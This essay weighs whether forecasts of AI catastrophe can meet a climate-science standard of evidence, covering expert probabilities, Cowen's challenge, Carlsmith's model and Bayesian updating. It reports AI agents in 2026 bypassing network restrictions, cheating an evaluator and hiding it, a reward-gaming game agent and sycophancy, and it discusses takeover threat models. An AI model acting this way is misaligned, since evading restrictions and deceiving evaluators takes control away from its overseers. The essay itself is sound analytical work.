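# Climate science as an evidence standard for forecasts about AI and other technologies not yet built

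## The claim about AI, the climate standard and the dispute between them

Climate change is the best-known case of scientists widely agreeing about a danger that lies largely in the future, and people now judge other warnings against it. Some critics say nobody should believe predictions of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) until the evidence resembles that for man-made warming: many kinds of evidence pointing the same way, models that have passed tests against data, and experts who broadly agree. People who take the predictions seriously answer that no warning about an unbuilt technology could meet that standard, even if it was true. Similar arguments arose over cigarettes, refrigerants and engineered microbes, and those cases give some idea of what evidence people can reasonably expect before a harm occurs.

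### The claim, and the harms it leaves out

The AI catastrophe claim is that future, more capable AI systems carry a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, in which every human dies, from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over events and the means of regaining it. A disaster that killed several million people would be catastrophic by the definition in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), but it would not count as comparable to extinction here. Disempowerment is the hardest outcome to classify because several senses of the word describe something well short of an existential catastrophe, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out,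 following the philosopher Adam Bales.

"Substantial" usually means a chance of about one in ten or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 25% to things going "really, really badly". These figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's event is vaguer than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform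 humans at every task. None of these numbers comes from a standard method. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each reflects a personal judgement of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to make safe and how well governments will handle it. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, but the more contested route is through AI systems that seek power for themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the argument for this second route in four steps: some AI systems will become capable enough to pose an existential risk; some capable systems will have goals that conflict with human goals; some of these will seek power to achieve their goals; and their success will permanently disempower humanity.

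The evidence for these steps is uneven. Systems that satisfy an objective as written but not as intended were already common in 2023. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles, crashing repeatedly, because hitting targets on the course earned more points than finishing. For power-seeking, Hadshar found formal proofs and some toy demonstrations but no convincing real-world example, and she called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". The proofs are also disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* finds significant obstacles in one informal and one leading formal version of the argument.

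AI systems already do harm, and claims about that harm are separate from the catastrophe claim. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, has linked sycophantic AI behaviour (responses that reinforce whatever a user already believes) to severe mental health incidents, including deaths (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Those deaths would be a reason for action even if the catastrophe claim were false. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the unintended behaviour that present systems sometimes show from "loss of control", a term they reserve for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. On evidence published before December 2025,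 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

That line became less clear in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN Panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) runs from "deviation",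 which causes some harm or inconvenience, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. People managed to stop the 2026 episode, so it was not strict loss of control, and the catastrophe claim concerns outcomes at that end of the scale.

Some critics use the same division to dismiss the claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) sorts AI risks into observable ones, which need governing now, and speculative ones, which it treats as a distraction. A forum post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, warns against "evidence mismatch", the habit of using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. That warning seems fair, but a break-in by AI agents can be evidence about the catastrophe claim without being a catastrophe itself. The open question is how strong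 that evidence is.

### What the climate standard asks for

The climate standard requires convergence, models tested against data and broad expert agreement before anyone treats a claim as established. A line of evidence is a body of findings from one method, with its own sources of error, and convergence (also called consilience) is agreement among several lines whose errors are largely independent. Testing a model requires measurable quantities. Climate researchers can measure temperature distributions, sea levels and species extinction rates, and have models that predict most of them statistically, whereas machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) observes. Expert agreement requires a way to identify the experts and find out what they jointly think. Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for this.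 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) held that AI policy had no genuine equivalent, though it predates the UN Panel, which was modelled on the climate body. It is also unclear who the experts on AI catastrophe would be. A commenter in the forum thread *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that technical AI researchers work on making progress locally and do not forecast its global effects.

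Climate research also supplies terms that the AI debate tends to use loosely. A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. Attribution means showing what caused a change already observed. A projection is a forecast of what will happen if given causes take given values. The AI catastrophe claim is a projection that rests on a proposed mechanism, such as Hadshar's four steps. It cannot include an attribution, because the catastrophe has not happened. So a critic who asks for "evidence like climate science has" could be asking for several things, only some of which anyone could supply in advance.

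### Likelihood ratios and independence

Why should convergence matter so much? The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an experiment would give a certain result half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. The result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updating, gives the effect on a person's odds:

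odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Take someone who starts at odds of 1:9, which is a probability of 10%, and who then meets three lines of evidence with a ratio of 5 each (the numbers are only an illustration). If the lines are independent, the ratios multiply:

1:9 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125:9, a probability of 125/134, or about 93%

Now suppose that all three restate one argument. The first statement has its full effect. After that, hearing the argument again is no more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, so each repetition has a ratio of 1:

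1:9 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 5:9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%

The two situations can look identical from the outside, since each presents three respectable lines of evidence. They differ only in how the lines depend on one another. The lines are independent in this sense if, once we suppose the claim true or suppose it false, learning one result doesn't help us guess the others. Independent lines can still be related, because if the claim is true, its truth is what makes them agree. An assumption that all three methods share, and that might be mistaken, breaks this condition. Most real cases fall between full independence and full dependence. If the second line had a ratio of only 2 once the first was known, and the third only 1.5 once both were known, the odds would be 15:9, or 62.5%.

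This makes it hard to count the lines of evidence about AI. A conceptual argument, a theorem and the opinion of researchers are not three separate lines to the extent that the opinion comes from the argument. Several of the six existential risk researchers whom Hadshar interviewed said that observations of actual systems formed only a small part of their reasons for concern. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that she gave conceptual arguments 60% of the weight and examples 40%, but admitted that she was more or less making the figures up. The published estimates of 10% or 20% raise the same problem. The people who gave them had already heard the case for catastrophe, so a reader who starts from one of these estimates and then adjusts it to reflect the same case has counted that case twice.

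### Belief, established status and action

People who argue about the "standard of evidence" for claims of AI catastrophe often confuse three questions: how probable the claims are, whether they are established science, and whether anyone should act on them.

The arithmetic above counts weak evidence as well as strong. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning as numbered premises and includes, among the unstated premises, that the claim about AI is extraordinary. An extraordinary claim has very low starting odds, and extraordinary proof is a very large combined likelihood ratio. The same three independent lines of evidence that took someone from odds of 1:9 to a probability of 93% would take someone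 who started at 1:999 to 125:999, or about 11%. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about the starting odds, which no list of findings about AI can settle by itself.

A claim is established when a scientific community can agree on it in public. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which throws out rumours and impressions that might reasonably sway an individual, because its rules have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. On this view, science aims to find evidence so strong that people agree whatever odds they started from. If two readers end at 93% and 11%, the evidence is not yet that strong. A claim can be probable, and even true, long before it is established. The post gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before a consensus formed. The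 UN Panel applied a similarly conservative rule to its first report. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters, according to The National, that the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding.

Whether to act on a risk depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting, as well as on probability. Almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and a passenger could reasonably refuse without scientific proof that it would crash. But precautions can have serious drawbacks too. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The UN Panel warns more sharply, on the page for its *Preliminary Report*, that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. *AI existential risk probabilities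 are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, accepts that point but objects that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much effort on the risk of alien invasion. Where a legislature should set its threshold for acting was a central issue in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety.

When the Panel presented its report in July 2026, its other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His statement touches on all three questions but answers only the one about what has been established. He was saying that no one has established that AI is safe. The statement gives no probability of harm, and it supports action only for someone who already thinks that developers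 should have to show that their systems are safe.

### The charge and the reply

The economist Tyler Cowen's demand for a tested model of AI catastrophe is a prominent version of the climate standard, and critics make much the same objection to all such demands, that they are impossible to meet. Much of the strength of the climate case comes from measurements of a change already under way, and nobody can take such measurements of a technology that does not exist. A true warning would therefore fail the test as surely as a false one, and people who insist on the test would learn only from the disaster that the warning was true.

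Defenders of the climate standard reply that a forecast's failure to meet it reflects real uncertainty. If nobody can yet gather the evidence that would justify confidence, nobody should yet be confident, even when there is a good reason the evidence is missing. With so little evidence, people's conclusions will mostly reflect the odds they started from, and someone who first thought the forecast unlikely and still does is not making the same mistake as a person who rejects the findings on climate.

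## Tyler Cowen's demand for a tested model of AI catastrophe

In May 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, went on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk and described a request he had been making of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. He had asked them for "any actual mathematical model" of how this would happen, according to excerpts in a forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He said that COVID and climate change have many models, which anyone can look at and judge, and which are then "tested against data". For AI, he said, he had found none after about twenty years of serious discussion. He said he wouldn't dismiss any idea, and he invited people to publish models so that others could argue about the assumptions.

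Cowen asked for a model with explicit assumptions and for a test of that model against data, two requests that people often conflate. Anyone can write down such a model, but testing it is harder because it requires real-world data. An epidemiologist who forecasts next month's deaths can check the forecast when the month ends, but someone who forecasts the end of humanity has no comparable date for checking it. Cowen also had a political reason for wanting a high standard. According to the episode summary he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

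### The models people offered

Some of Cowen's critics answered that his test would have rejected a warning that came true. In their example, someone ten million years ago claims that the descendants of chimpanzees may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals live on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there is no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. The person can only tell speculative stories in which the chimpanzees' descendants invent weapons. Ground sloths did die out in the Americas after people arrived, though researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed.

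The example is memorable, but whoever chose it knew the outcome. Ten million years ago, a forecaster could have made similar predictions about hundreds of other pairs of animals. Nearly all would have been wrong, and a sceptic who dismissed every one would have had an excellent record. The example also depends on its date. Twenty thousand years ago, an observer could have seen people killing large animals with spears in Europe and Asia, and inferred that sloths might be at risk. That evidence was available before the extinction, though only very late.

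One reader of the forum post tried to give Cowen what he wanted by building a small simulation. In it, alignment (how well the goals of AI systems match what people want) rises at first, then falls quickly once the systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The builder called it too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen, who by the builder's account agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, because a simulation like this can show what follows if deception overtakes oversight, but not whether that will happen in real systems. Another reader thought the whole exercise was worse than useless and called it a "pretense of knowledge", the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for claiming more precision than a subject allows.

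A more serious candidate had existed since before the podcast. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability. He put the overall chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He described his estimates as unstable and subjective, and offered them mainly because numbers communicate a guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" does. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned his argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a program for building visual models of uncertain quantities. The catastrophe happens in the model if all of the following hold:

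1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that can plan and that understand their strategic situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look useful.
4. People build and deploy the power-seeking kind anyway.
5. Those systems are able to cause a large global catastrophe.
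6. The human response fails to stop them from taking over completely.
7. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it.

The user enters six probabilities covering these steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the program multiplies them. Multiplication makes the result very sensitive to the user's general outlook. A user who enters 0.7 for all six gets 0.7⁶, or about 12%, while one who enters 0.4 gets 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The second result is roughly a thirtieth of the first, even though the two users don't disagree wildly at any single step.

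Real users' results also differ widely. One set of inputs shown in the article gives 0.37%. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and supply their own numbers, the median result was 9.15%, and a curve fitted to the spread suggests that about one expert in twenty would give a figure above 27%. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question, so the model gives no result for them. The article acknowledges that two experts may put the same probability at 15% and 80%, which rarely happens when two meteorologists forecast rain, and that a calculation of expected benefits based on an aggregate of such numbers would be hard to defend.

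Bates uses another quantitative model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and reaches a different best estimate, about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very high combinations can pull the average far above the typical result. That is a reasonable statistical point, but it doesn't show which inputs to believe, and neither model has a record of successful predictions.

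Cowen was wrong to say that nobody had produced a model, if a chain of conditional probabilities counts as one. Carlsmith stated his premises, and people have argued about them. But neither he nor the Analytica team could test their models against data.

### What Cowen has said since

In July 2026 Cowen signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement about AI and the economy that opens by claiming AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement began with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and was approaching 2,000 within days. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution on a vastly shorter timeline. Nobody has tested a model of that transformation against data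 either. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the economist Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said "we are driving in the fog".

Cowen's signature shows that he will support some preparation for an AI forecast before the evidence is in, so anyone who uses his 2023 remarks to argue against every precaution is going further than he does. It doesn't show that he holds extinction to one standard and the economy to another. The statement says what AI "may" and "could" do, which is a far weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction, and it mostly calls for studying the effects and preparing for them.

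John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution said on a Cato Institute podcast that it made no sense to admit ignorance of what AI will do and then insist on steering it immediately. He thinks people can react to labour-market effects if they appear. He also called research on the economic effects of climate change a century from now "extraordinarily low quality". Even climate research meets Cowen's standard only in part, because physical climate models have passed tests against observed warming, but models of the economic effects a century from now can't yet be tested.

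By September 2026 Cowen had issued a new challenge, asking people worried about AI for predictions an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people mostly give him bullish investment advice. They think AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias did well by following their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

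Cowen's blunter version, "why don't you short the market?", comes up in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Selling shares short pays off when prices fall. Someone who expects AI companies to boom until shortly before a disaster would lose money during the boom and be unable to collect after the disaster, so the shortage of such bets is weak evidence that the risk is low. Shapira, who argues the pessimistic side, finds Cowen's argument about interest rates stronger. People who expected to be dead or extremely rich in ten years would have less reason to save, so long-term rates should rise. This is a better test because investors don't have to survive the catastrophe for it to work. But it measures what investors believe, and they have the same thin evidence as everyone else.

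### Whether anyone could meet the demand

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that people cannot expect a conclusive case for or against the risk. He takes the risk seriously but refuses to give a probability, because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that he says obstruct good arguments on both sides. Some of them apply much more widely beyond AI than others.

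One problem with demanding a detailed model is that the details could be dangerous. The most convincing argument that AI could kill everyone would be a concrete account of how, and a sufficiently concrete account is a set of instructions. Nielsen's example is a recipe for making an antimatter bomb cheaply, which would persuade people far better than the suggestion that an AI might find one. He had heard an AI investor complain that the "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things go wrong, and he thinks we should be glad they don't. This problem applies to any catastrophe that someone could cause deliberately by following a recipe, including an engineered pandemic. It doesn't apply to climate change, because explaining how carbon dioxide warms the planet doesn't enable anyone to warm it. Even for weapons, the danger is mainly a reason not to publish the details. Governments have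 long had people with clearance assess secret weapon designs, and experts on AI could do something similar. Outsiders would then have to take the experts' word for it, but that is better than having no evidence.

Another paradox is that a strong enough warning prevents the harm it predicts. If somebody in the early 1940s had proved that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would probably not have built them, and the prediction would never have come true. This applies to every forecast of avoidable harm. Nielsen uses climate change as an example, since fears about warming have helped drive investment in renewable energy. But the paradox doesn't seem to excuse missing evidence, because a warning has to persuade people before it can prevent anything. Climate projections are also conditional, so a fall in emissions doesn't refute a projection for high emissions. The paradox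 is a problem for unconditional predictions, and for probabilities of doom given without stating what people are assumed to do.

The remaining paradox is specific to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a human can describe a path to extinction in detail, then finding that path didn't take superhuman intelligence. Nielsen compares this to the trouble novelists have in writing characters much cleverer than themselves. He thinks something can still be known about the future, because a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics. A result can also be predictable when the steps aren't, as when a weak chess player is sure of losing to the best program in the world. But that confidence comes from a very large number of earlier games, and there is no comparable record of conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. The paradox therefore explains why the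 final steps of the story are vague, but it doesn't excuse missing evidence for earlier steps, such as whether capable systems develop goals that conflict with ours.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, come closer to Cowen's request because they ask what a useful model would have to contain. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but they take no position on whether it is true. They call the hypothesis a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

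Their rocket example shows their method most clearly. Alice points a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob don't need a complete theory of spaceflight to examine Bob's argument, but any model they use has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time. A diagram with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is otherwise.

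The argument about AI has four parts. First, we can't specify our values perfectly. Second, an imperfectly specified goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, people depend on that environment, so extreme disruption kills them. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI will find a way around our restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each part and add a general condition about accuracy (NC0). They list another condition, FS, for anyone who wants a rigorous proof.

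| Condition | What the model needs | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| NC0 | Its makers at least tried to represent the real phenomenon accurately | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| NC1 | Things people care about, such as "humans" or "harm", are not basic elements of the model | An agent whose two actions carry the labels "help" and "harm" |
| NC2 | The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, virtual-conference software full of inert objects |
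| NC3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| NC4 | The agent has a possible way round restrictions: other agents that respond flexibly to it, the ability to copy itself, restrictions located inside the environment, or dynamics its designer doesn't know about | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |
| FS | Excellent experts could find nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is | The real world |

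Each condition seems to make a model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Mathematicians can solve toy problems, but these leave out what the argument is about, and the real world is far too complex for proof. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building increasingly powerful AI and so running the risk under investigation. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

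They rightly hedge this conclusion, since they haven't proved that no manageable model could satisfy all the conditions. More importantly, nobody asks climate science for FS. The climate isn't formally solvable either, and climate modellers run approximate simulations and compare the results with observations. Cowen asked for a model tested against data, so the difficulty of proving theorems about AI doesn't excuse anybody from meeting his demand. The difficulty of experimenting safely is more relevant. It affects every forecast of an unprecedented and irreversible event, including nuclear winter, but not forecasts of technology in general.

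The paper also leaves room for splitting the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle, such as how quickly AI could improve itself. In the computer game Factorio, miners produce the material for more miners, and growth is explosive until the ore patches are full. A compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) can also compile an improved version of itself, but nobody expects that to lead to an explosion. Whether AI research is more like the miners or the compiler depends on how much capability each additional unit of effort adds, which people can measure before any catastrophe. A good answer would replace one of the guesses needed for the model Cowen asked for, though it would not be that model itself.

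### The objection to the probabilities

If the evidence is this hard to get, sceptics can reasonably ask what the published probabilities are based on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their concern is with governments using these forecasts, because governments need to be able to explain to people why they are restricting what those people can do. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

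Inductive estimates come from past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these gives us evidence about whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

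Deductive estimates come from a reliable theory. Asteroid impact is one of the few existential risks whose probability can be usefully estimated by combining theory and observation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk, by contrast, depends on technical progress and politics, which nobody has equations to predict.

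That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. At the extremes, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

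We also can't easily tell from track records which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare risk enormously without anyone noticing. But this argument matters most for the difference between 1% and one in a million. Someone who habitually gave 10% to things that practically never happen would stand out after about thirty forecasts, because the chance of thirty independent 10% events all failing to occur is only about 4%. That would expose a general habit of exaggeration, but not a forecaster who was good on elections and bad on AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem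 for the estimates in this debate.

They also see reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high estimate can be a way to show that one belongs among people who work on AI safety. The 2025 survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about them.

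The trouble with missing theory isn't unique to AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that whenever an expert calculates a risk, the answer assumes that the expert's argument is sound. Writing P for probability, the full calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

They applied this to the reassuring calculations about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. When a calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of an error in the calculation can easily matter more than the calculation itself. The chance of error also matters when the estimate is alarming. If an argument like Carlsmith's gives 10%, and you think it is as likely to be flawed as sound, the estimate you would make without it still gets half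 the weight. You end up at 5.5% if that estimate is 1%, and at 15% if it is 20%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that high stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, and replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. That may be a good reason to act on a rough estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Ajeya Cotra probably wrote the 2026 Planned Obsolescence post that compared science to a court. She has written for the blog and works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the post mentions colleagues there. Its author is more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are but has a good deal of sympathy for them. The author defends science's conservative rules, expecting that if policymakers needed less science behind their decisions, the result would be vaccine bans and other "destructive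 crackpottery" sooner than thoughtful AI regulation.

The post also says that these rules have a serious chance of getting us killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, to avoid the risk of having to do their normal work without AI. By the time researchers had a careful answer about one generation of tools, people were using the next. The post doesn't expect the evidence on AI ever to be as robust as the evidence on greenhouse gases or tobacco, but it hopes for a real consensus in time to support serious technical standards, partly because each new generation of systems gives researchers more to test.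 On this view, meeting the demand for scientific evidence is slow and dangerous, but not impossible.

### Uncertainty and safety

Critics of the sceptics reply that not knowing the risk is no reason to feel safe. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander summarised this argument as the claim that we have no idea what will happen and therefore everything will be fine.

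Alexander asks us to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. We'd have no idea what to expect, but we wouldn't relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because the length of the list depends on how inventive we are. Looking for a base rate doesn't help either. A hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have failed to kill us, which suggests a rate near zero. But by Alexander's count, one human-like species has given rise to a cleverer one about a dozen times, and the older species always disappeared. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that reference classes can't settle the question, but he doesn't think the answer defaults to zero, and his own estimate is 33%.

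Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% probability. By that rule, someone totally uncertain about AI's future would give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone immortal" and "governments ban AI for good". No two of these can be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Alexander is still right that anyone who gives a number, even a very low one, needs a reason for it.

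Cowen argued that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how everything will fit together, so people who keep thinking about the distant future will talk themselves into pessimism. If that's right, persuasive arguments for doom would be about equally likely to exist whether or not doom was coming, so their existence is little evidence either way. This weakens the case for a high estimate of the risk, but it doesn't by itself justify a low one or show that going ahead with AI is safe.

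The same scepticism creates a problem for Cowen's demand. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, then nobody could have produced the tested model he asked for on EconTalk, and he learns nothing new from its absence. This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they claim only that the numbers are too unreliable for policy. But as Englander pointed out in a comment on their essay, they then can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or likely to increase the risk.

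### How much a failed test should lower the probability

Someone might give the AI catastrophe claim a 10% probability and then learn that it has failed a test of evidence. How far they should lower their estimate depends on how much more likely the claim would be to fail that test if it were false than if it were true (the likelihood ratio).

Suppose that no true claim could have passed the test by now and that a false one would fail as well. Failure was certain either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1:

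1:9 × 1 = 1:9, a probability of 10%

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a real risk would have produced convincing evidence by now with a probability of 0.6, and that a false alarm would have seemed to with a probability of 0.05. The chance of failing is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false:

1:9 × (0.4 / 0.95) ≈ 0.42:9, a probability of about 4.5%

The first calculation supports the people who say the bar is impossible to meet, but failing a test that no one could pass doesn't change anyone's estimate, whether it is 10% or a sceptic's 0.1%. Showing that the demand is unfair adds no evidence for the claim. In the second calculation, the sceptics are right that the lack of a tested model counts against the risk, although 4.5% is still far too high to ignore.

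The important number is the 0.6. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 0.05, this is what happens when it changes:

| Chance that a real risk would have shown itself by now | Probability if no such evidence appears | Probability if it does appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 67% |

Someone who thinks the absence of evidence counts heavily against a risk is assuming that a real risk would almost certainly have produced evidence by now. If that evidence then appears, it ought to change that person's mind dramatically. People who expect an AI to hide its intentions until it can win can discount years without evidence, but they can't then treat a misbehaving AI system as powerful confirmation, because on their view a dangerous system would have behaved well.

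The answer also depends on which test we mean. Even if the risk were real, a mathematical model of human extinction would almost certainly not have been built and checked against data by May 2023, so failing Cowen's literal test should hardly change anyone's mind. A broader test is whether capable AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, get round restrictions, or seek resources that nobody gave them. If the risk is real, evidence of that kind is much more likely to have appeared by now, so what AI agents did in 2026 is relevant in a way that modelling in 2023 could not have been.

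Some people seem to change their minds in response to what they can see, though Nielsen thought that only a change of tribe would shift most people's basic view of the risk. The economics writer Noah Smith changed his view a lot in three years. In early 2023 he argued that language models could not destroy humanity, because they could only talk, and talking could kill us only if they persuaded us to destroy ourselves or taught us how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he still thinks he was probably right about the models of that time, but he is now much more worried about AI killing us. His old argument doesn't cover systems that can act for themselves.

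## Climate change: the evidence before and after warming was observed

When Tyler Cowen named climate change as a subject whose models people have tested against data, he was describing the field as it stood in 2023. For most of its history, climate science had a mechanism for warming and some calculations, but no observed warming that anyone could confidently attribute to human activity. That earlier period is a better comparison for claims about technology that nobody has built yet.

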